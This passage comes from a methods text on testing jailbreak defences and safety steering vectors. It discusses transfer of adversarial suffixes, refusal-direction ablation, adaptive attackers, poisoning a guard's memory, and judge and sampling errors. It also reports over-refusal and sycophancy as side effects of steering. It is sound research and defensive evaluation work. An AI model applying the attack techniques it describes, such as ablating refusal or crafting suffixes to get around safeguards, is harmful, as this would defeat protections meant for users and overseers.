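They also changed the purpose of the attack, training LeakGauge on attempts to obtain the protected text word for word and testing it on attempts to obtain its meaning, for example in translation. With new texts and new templates, the average AUC across 11 models was 0.939, compared with 0.995 when the training and test attacks had the same purpose. The standard deviation across models was 0.10, so the drop in AUC must have been much larger for some models.

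### Held-out models

An adversarial prompt is text, so a researcher can give the same prompt to another model. Zou and colleagues fitted suffixes to openly available models and tried them on commercial ones. When they allowed several suffixes per request, they succeeded on more than 85% of requests with GPT-3.5 but only about 2% with Claude 2. They suggested that the suffixes worked well on GPT models partly because Vicuna, which they had used to fit the suffixes, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Models can therefore be related too, and success on a related model is weaker evidence of general transfer.

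An activation vector computed for one model normally cannot be used in another. Llama 2 7B has activations with 4,096 numbers and Llama 2 13B has 5,120, so a vector from one does not fit the other. Even when the lengths match, each model learns its own internal directions, and the hundredth number in one need not correspond to the hundredth in the other. Researchers therefore compute a new vector for each model. Arditi and colleagues, for example, tested one recipe by computing 13 vectors, one per model. Each vector needs its own evidence that it transfers to new prompts.

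Some detectors fall between these two cases. LeakGauge's small network takes as input the probabilities a language model assigns to a fixed sentence. Any language model can supply these, so Zhang, Dong and colleagues could train the network on one model and apply it unchanged to another. The AUC ranged from 0.87 to 0.97 between models of the same family and varied more between families.

A method that works with one model can fail with another. Choi and colleagues reran MEMBRANE with several models in place of the original Qwen3-8B. On requests disguised by AutoDAN-Turbo, F1 was 93.4% with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 but 25.9% with the 4-billion-parameter version, below the 32.9% that the smaller model scored with no guard.

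Apparent differences between models can also come from chance when a method is refitted to each one. With its published settings, which include a random seed, MTK caught every SAA prompt on Mistral and almost none on Llama 3. The seed determines the stored examples, among other things. When Tehabsim and colleagues tried 50 seeds on Mistral, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. The range was the same when they kept the test prompts fixed and redrew only the stored examples. Steering vectors probably vary less from sample to sample.

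### Adaptive attackers

All the tests so far use a fixed collection of prompts or attacks, and their usual summary is an average. An adversary has no reason to attack in the average way. He can try several methods, see which works and concentrate on it. For m attacks in a test, the two quantities are:

average = (1/m) × Σ ASR(aⱼ)

worst case = max ASR(a), over all attacks a available to the adversary

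Here ASR(a) is the attack success rate of attack a. On HarmBench, MEMBRANE's guard admitted 16.0%, 22.3%, 8.2%, 0.3%, 0.0% and 20.5% of harmful requests under the six attacks. The highest rate, 22.3%, is about twice the average of 11.2%.

An adversary who can try all six attacks on the same request will succeed at least 22.3% of the time, which is the rate if the attacks succeed on the same requests. The rate rises to about 53% if they succeed independently and 67.3% if they succeed on entirely different requests. These figures cover only six known methods. An adversary who designs a seventh for this particular guard may do better, so the worst result in a fixed test is only a lower bound on the true worst case.

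According to Fomin, Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks in 2025 and argued that static tests overstate robustness. Fomin treats adaptive attacks and changes of dataset as complementary tests. A defence could withstand an adaptive attacker on familiar types of request and still fail on ordinary prompts from a new source, or the reverse.

An attack may be called adaptive because it responds to the replies it receives, even if it was not designed to evade the defence being tested. Nayan and colleagues put AdvGuard between a model and two attacks that revise their queries in response to the replies they receive, including refusals. The attacks recovered the exact hidden instructions in at most 1% of cases, but they had not been designed to avoid the query patterns that AdvGuard detects. Nayan and colleagues argue that an attacker who varied their queries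 enough to escape detection would need many more of them. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also excluded attackers who spread their queries over several accounts.

Choi and colleagues went further in one respect by letting a simulated attacker write false entries directly into MEMBRANE's memory. When false entries made up 20% of the memory, refusals of benign requests rose to 32.1%, but the success of harmful requests hardly increased. They did not test an attacker who also knows the guard's instructions and writes entries to exploit them. The result of an adaptive test always depends on the attacker's knowledge, skill and budget, so a failed attack does not rule out a weakness that another attacker could find.

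Defenders can also adapt to an attack vector. A developer might retrain a model until a known refusal direction has little effect, but someone with access to the new weights could then compute another vector. The old vector's failure is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe, and the recomputed vector is the more relevant test of safety. The right procedure depends on whether the claim is about a particular vector or the model's security.

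### Private and fresh red-team sets

Developers can train on any published benchmark, deliberately or by accident. A private test set avoids this if its owner keeps it out of training, and a newly written set avoids it for models trained before the prompts existed. Laboratories describe such sets in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5 series report scores on unpublished conversations built around cases that existing models had handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Such a set is useful for finding remaining weaknesses, but it is biased against the models whose failures were used to build it, so a new model can appear to improve on an old one without being any better. For example, if two models each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other, the first will score 0% and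 the second 90% on a set made entirely of the first model's recorded failures.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) includes results on prompt-injection attacks from an outside company, Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt, about 34% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 5% chance of success, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would have been about 40% and more than 99%, so some situations were evidently much harder to attack than others. The single-attempt average alone would have hidden both this variation and the danger of repeated attempts.

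Outsiders usually cannot check a private set for duplicates, mislabelled prompts or similarity to the developer's training data. If the same team writes the safety training data and the private test, the two may share wording and assumptions even if they have no prompts in common. An external owner reduces that risk. A private set also loses its independence if a developer reads the failures and trains the next model to fix them, because the set is then being used for selection even if it stays private.

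### Combining the tests

These practices complement one another because a researcher can vary the request, the attack and the model separately. For example, she might calibrate a defensive vector on benchmark A with five attacks, then test it on benchmark B with a sixth. If it still works, she has evidence that it transfers to new requests and a new attack at once. If it fails, she also has to test benchmark B with the old attacks and benchmark A with the new one to tell which change was responsible. Zhang, Dong and colleagues used this design for LeakGauge.

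Held-out behaviours are the easiest test to start with, since a vector that fails on new requests from its own collection is unlikely to do well elsewhere. Testing on a new benchmark then shows whether the effect depends on that collection. New attack families and an adaptive attacker matter more for a defence, because real adversaries choose their methods. A claim about language models in general requires the recipe to work on several models that are not closely related. A private prompt set can strengthen any of these tests if developers might have trained on the public prompts.

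Adaptive testing also produces prompts for later fixed tests. Developers can test a new version of a defence on prompts that defeated an earlier one, but they can no longer count that attack as held out because they have seen it.

| Practice | What is unseen | Claim it supports | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out behaviours | Requests from the same collection | The effect is not tied to the original requests | Habits of the collection; new attacks |
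| Held-out attacks | A family of attacks | The defence works beyond the attacks used to build it | Close relatives left in training; shared sources |
| Held-out models | A model | A prompt transfers, or a recipe for vectors works again | Whether each vector transfers to new prompts |
| Cross-benchmark test with a frozen vector | Requests, wording and usually their source | The vector works beyond its calibration collection | Wording that benchmarks share; new attacks |
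| Adaptive attacker | Attacks designed or revised against the defence | The defence withstood this attacker with this budget | Stronger attackers; ordinary prompts from new sources |
| Private or fresh set | Prompts that were unavailable for training | The score does not come from training on the test | Flaws that outsiders cannot check; gradual loss of independence |

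## Running and reporting a cross-benchmark test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a defensive vector, meant to make a chat model refuse more harmful requests, works on prompts from outside its calibration set. She has to make sure that any difference in results comes from the source of the prompts and not from something else that changed between the tests.

### The order of work

1. Name the claim. It might be that, on direct English requests from new sources, the vector lowers the share of unsafe answers by at least ten percentage points and raises refusals of harmless requests by no more than two. Without a fixed claim, she could look at the results first and then choose a claim that fits them.
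2. Choose the sources. She traces where each collection's prompts came from, including the harmless ones, and assigns whole sources to calibration, selection or testing. Otherwise she may test the vector on a close relative of its calibration set.
3. Group near-duplicates across all the collections and keep each group on one side of the split, so that the test contains no rewordings of calibration prompts.
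4. Calibrate on the calibration set alone, and repeat with several random samples from it. A single sample can produce an unusually good or bad vector.
5. Select the layer, token position, strength and any threshold on separate prompts, ideally from another source. The winner's score on those prompts is too high because of selection bias, so it doesn't count as a test result.
6. Freeze and record everything: the vector, its settings, the system prompt, the chat template, the numerical precision, the decoding method, the maximum answer length, the judge and any rules for excluding answers. This rules out small adjustments that she would make only after a disappointing score.
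7. Test once, running every condition on every benchmark before looking at any scores. If she finds a bug, she fixes it, reruns everything and reports both results. Any prompts that have influenced the design become development data, which is why the REACT researchers removed the 40 they had consulted. This step prevents tuning on the test.
8. Report every benchmark separately, including any on which the vector failed. If a useless vector has an independent 5% chance of appearing to work on each of five benchmarks, it has a 23% chance of appearing to work on at least one. Reporting only that benchmark would turn luck into a finding.

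### What changes along with the prompts

The unmodified model usually gives unsafe answers at a different rate on a new benchmark, partly because benchmarks contain different mixtures of harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 24 prompts from each of 11 categories of harm, first plain and then disguised by jailbreaks. On the plain prompts, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. The jailbreaks raised the share for violent crimes by 15.11 percentage points and lowered the share for sexual content by 2.64.

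The mix of categories alone can therefore make an effect look large or small. With the same models and attacks, a benchmark of three-quarters violent crimes and one-quarter sexual content would show a rise of 10.7 points, while one with the proportions reversed would show a rise of 1.8 points. Researchers can make two benchmarks more comparable by reporting each category separately or by averaging the categories with the same weights on both.

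Across all categories, the jailbreaks raised the unsafe share by 7.57 points, compared with 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark. Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller increase is not evidence that models have become safer, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge had all changed.

The system prompt can matter even more than the choice of requests. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction by editing the models' weights, which has the same effect as removing it from the activations. They then ran the edited models on the same 159 HarmBench requests with and without the default system prompt:

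| Model | Attack success, default system prompt | Attack success, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

On Llama 2 7B, the system prompt made a difference of 57 points with the same vector and requests. The share of safe outputs under REACT differed by only 7 points between its independent and related test sets, although that was a different model and intervention. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the wording alone does not explain the difference. An attacker who has the weights can leave out the system prompt. For a defence, the most relevant test uses the deployed model's prompt.

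Leaving out the system prompt can lower an attack's success rate as well as raise it. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the adversarial-suffix attack of Zou and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B in several reasonable set-ups. With a system prompt, the attack succeeded 71% to 85% of the time, depending on details such as the chat template and numerical precision. Without one, it succeeded 47% of the time. Researchers therefore can't correct for a missing system prompt by assuming it shifts every score the same way.

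Answer length and decoding also need to stay the same. Arditi and colleagues capped each answer at 512 tokens and used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Beyer and colleagues argue for judging the whole answer, since that is what a user would see. A short limit could make a defensive vector look effective when it only delays the harmful part, for example by adding a long disclaimer first. Beyer and colleagues also point out that deployed chatbots usually sample their answers. A model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still sometimes produce harmful answers when sampled.

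### Sampling error

Even when all these conditions match, two benchmarks will rarely give exactly the same score. If a share p of n independent prompts succeed, the standard error and the approximate 95% interval are

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

interval = p ± 1.96 × SE

For a rate of 80% on 100 prompts, the standard error is 4 points and the interval extends about 8 points either side. On 159 prompts, it extends about 6 points. The standard error of the difference between the two benchmarks is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 5.1 points, so the difference is uncertain by about 10 points either way. If a vector scored 80% on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and 72% on the 159 from HarmBench, the drop could easily be due to chance. Reducing the uncertainty to 5 points either way would take about 490 prompts in each benchmark.

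Few safety benchmarks are that large, and Beyer and colleagues report that some papers use as few as 40 prompts. In their example, 75 successes on 150 prompts give an interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. They calculate it with the exact Clopper-Pearson method, which also works near 0% and 100%, where the simple formula fails. If a defended model gives no unsafe answers to 100 prompts, the simple formula yields zero uncertainty, but the exact interval extends to 3.6%.

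### Controls on the same prompts

A researcher can measure a vector's effect more precisely by running the steered and unmodified models on the same prompts. Let b be the number of prompts where the vector turns an unsafe answer into a safe one, and c the number where it does the reverse. Then

improvement = (b − c)/n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the unmodified model gives 30 unsafe answers to 100 prompts and the steered model gives 20. If the models answered different prompts, the improvement would be 10 points with an uncertainty of 12, so it could be due to chance. If they answered the same prompts, and the vector made 12 unsafe answers safe and 2 safe answers unsafe, the uncertainty would be 7 points and the improvement would be clear. Using the same prompts helps because a difficult prompt is difficult for both models. It would not help if the vector made 25 unsafe answers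 safe and 15 safe answers unsafe, because the uncertainty would again be 12 points. Publishing these two counts, b and c, separately lets readers see how many answers the vector made worse.

Results can be paired by prompt within a benchmark but not between benchmarks, because no prompt in one corresponds to a prompt in the other. To test whether the improvement shrank on a new benchmark, a researcher has to combine the uncertainties of the improvements on the two benchmarks.

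The researcher also runs random vectors on every benchmark, scaled as in Luo and colleagues' comparison. If the real vector lowers the unsafe share by 10 points and random vectors lower it by 8, the real vector's direction accounts for little of the effect.

A vector can outperform random vectors for a different reason than its name suggests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tests vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy that were not built to affect refusal. Across six models, these vectors raised the attack success rate on JailbreakBench by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. With one simple jailbreak, the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in these effects in five of the six models. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced the vector's effect on attack success.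 The same check would show whether an "honesty" vector improves safety through honesty or just by making the model refuse more.

Repeated runs address a different source of error. If the model samples its answers, one prompt can produce a safe answer in one run and an unsafe one in the next. With k runs per prompt, the squared standard error is

SE² = (V₁ + V₂/k)/n

where V₁ is the variance between prompts and V₂ is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. Suppose the success rate is 80% on 100 prompts, with V₁ = 0.12 and V₂ = 0.04. Five runs per prompt reduce the standard error only from 4.0 points to 3.6, and no number of runs can reduce it below 3.5. Three runs on 100 prompts therefore do not count as 300 prompts. Different random seeds for calibration answer yet another question, namely how much the vector depends on the calibration sample. The researcher should report the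 spread across those seeds as well as the average, and never only the best one.

### Errors by the judge

The intervals above assume that the judge is always right. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges, the HarmBench classifier and a StrongREJECT model, on 5.27 million answers. The judges' attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. *MultiBreak* (2026) found a difference of about 30% between two newer judges on each of two models, so such gaps probably persist. But the choice of judge sometimes matters less. When Choi and colleagues resubmitted 14,584 stored judgments to a model from another family, no score on AgentHarm changed by more than 0.3 points.

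When judges disagree, at least one is wrong, but measuring their errors requires human labels. The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and finds them, on average, only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which are the easiest answers to judge, so the result applies to difficult cases rather than a whole benchmark. It still matters for attacks that try many variants of a prompt until a judge flags one. In one comparison, such an attack had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

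*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found much better agreement. The best of six judges, JADES, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 answers that included refusals, and on 95.2% of a second set of 330 that did not. JailbreakBench's judging method, run on a different model from the original, agreed on 85.5% of the second set, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged as successful attacks were real successes. Mu's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 30 answers and missed about 18. It would therefore have reported an attack success rate of 26% (85 successes) instead of the 22% (73) that people counted. The error is fairly small because the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled.

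The judge's mistakes may not cancel in the same way once a vector changes how the model writes. Suppose 40% of answers are truly unsafe both with and without the vector, so it has no effect on safety. The judge correctly flags 90% of the unmodified model's unsafe answers but only 60% of the steered model's, perhaps because those are less fluent. It also wrongly flags 10% of the safe answers from both. The measured unsafe share would then be 42% without the vector and 30% with it, an apparent improvement of 12 points.

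*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting for such errors with a sample of human labels. The standard correction is

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. With separate error rates for the two models, the formula gives 40% for both, which is correct. If the researcher measured the error rates only on the unmodified model and used them for both, the steered model's rate would come out as 25%. The correction would have increased the false improvement from 12 points to 15.

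Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem with real models, though the judge was grading exam answers for correctness, not harmfulness. The study measured a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models made the better model look worse. A steering test therefore needs human labels for both steered and unmodified answers, including some that the judge did not flag. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new method.

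A judge's error rates on one set of answers may not hold on another. On human-labelled answers, the judge that Maple and colleagues used missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those rates held in the full benchmark, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe, but it flagged only 11.08% on plain prompts and 18.65% on disguised ones. Correcting these results with the human-labelled error rates would therefore give a negative number of unsafe answers. The full benchmark probably contained more answers that were easy to judge, such as outright refusals.

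### Harmless requests and unrelated behaviours

Adding a refusal vector can make a model refuse nearly everything, as Sheng and colleagues' fixed vector did. A defensive vector therefore needs a frozen test on harmless requests too, including both ordinary and alarmingly worded ones, all from sources that its developers did not use for calibration. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) did not test adding a refusal vector, both because of this over-refusal and because the unmodified models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, which left little room for improvement.

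Siu and colleagues also looked for changes in behaviour that had nothing to do with a vector's purpose. They built vectors to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination (false or unsupported statements) or reduce bias, and tested five steering methods on three main models. Their 18 datasets cover nine areas, including reasoning, social behaviour and moral judgment. They summarise the side effects in one number:

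entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

The average covers all datasets outside the area the vector targets. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling, but a single figure still may not show where the damage is. If a vector lowers one of nine scores by 30 points and leaves the others unchanged, entanglement is 10 points, the same as if all nine had changed by 10.

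Some side effects were large. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and attempts to prolong a conversation, worsened by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal worsened commonsense moral judgment by up to 26%, although this varied greatly between models. Vectors against hallucination shifted models' political views by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, so a researcher who checked only a reasoning benchmark would have found almost no side effects.

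Siu and colleagues reduced the damage by discarding any setting that changed the models' next-token predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering was more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Applying the vector only to prompts that resembled its targets also helped, except with bias, where the targets looked so much like ordinary instructions that the vector was applied too often. The study did not test a vector that increases refusal, but its results give good reason to measure the side effects of one.

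No project can test every behaviour, but a reasonable minimum covers harmless requests, general ability and the behaviours that matter most in the intended use. Developers of a medical assistant, for example, would want to know whether a safety vector makes the assistant more likely to agree with a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis.

### Cost, small benchmarks and reused tests

Researchers with little computing power can still test a frozen vector on several benchmarks, because it needs no optimisation on the test prompts. Tests on harmless requests take little computation for the same reason. Running a model with and without the vector on JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench's text behaviours takes about 2,500 answers. The adversarial-suffix attack takes much more computation. Beyer and colleagues calculate that it needs 256,000 forward passes (runs of the model's calculation)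 for each prompt at its default settings. An answer of 512 tokens takes about 512 passes, so attacking one prompt takes roughly as much computation as generating 500 answers, and the vector test on all four benchmarks takes roughly as much as attacking five prompts.

Random vectors and repeated runs multiply the compute required, and running optimised attacks on every prompt may be infeasible. In that case, the researcher can run the most compute-intensive tests on a subset of prompts that she chooses in advance and publishes. Beyer and colleagues warn that undocumented subsets only shift the work to later researchers, who have to rerun every earlier method on their own prompts to make a fair comparison.

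A second objection is that small benchmarks are good enough, which is fair when the aim is to show that a vector does something. Beyer and colleagues concede that 50 prompts can establish a large effect, and REACT's gain of 53 points would have been obvious on that many. But the loss from transfer may be only a few points, and a small test can't distinguish that from no loss. Beyer and colleagues also cite a study in which 100 carefully chosen questions approximated models' scores on a test of more than 15,000. Those questions came from the same collection as the full test, so the result is weak evidence about prompts from elsewhere. When there are few prompts, a report should give a wide interval rather than claim that two benchmarks gave the same result.

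The hardest objection to answer is that everyone reuses the same public tests. Even a researcher who runs JailbreakBench only once has probably read papers that report which methods work on it, and those papers influenced her design. Freezing her own vector does not remove that influence. Beyer and colleagues cite a somewhat reassuring study, which found that improvements to model architecture developed on one dataset often hold up on others. If safety research is similar, reuse does more harm to a claim that a vector makes 95% of answers safe than to a claim that it works better than another vector.

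Private tests reduce the problem but are less open. Maple and colleagues keep their attacks and disguised prompts secret, partly to prevent developers from fitting models to them, and let only authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine them. A small team can do something similar by writing or commissioning a few hundred new requests and making sure that whoever designs the vector doesn't read them. If it can't do that, it can at least set aside one public benchmark it has never used and list the ones it has used in earlier projects.
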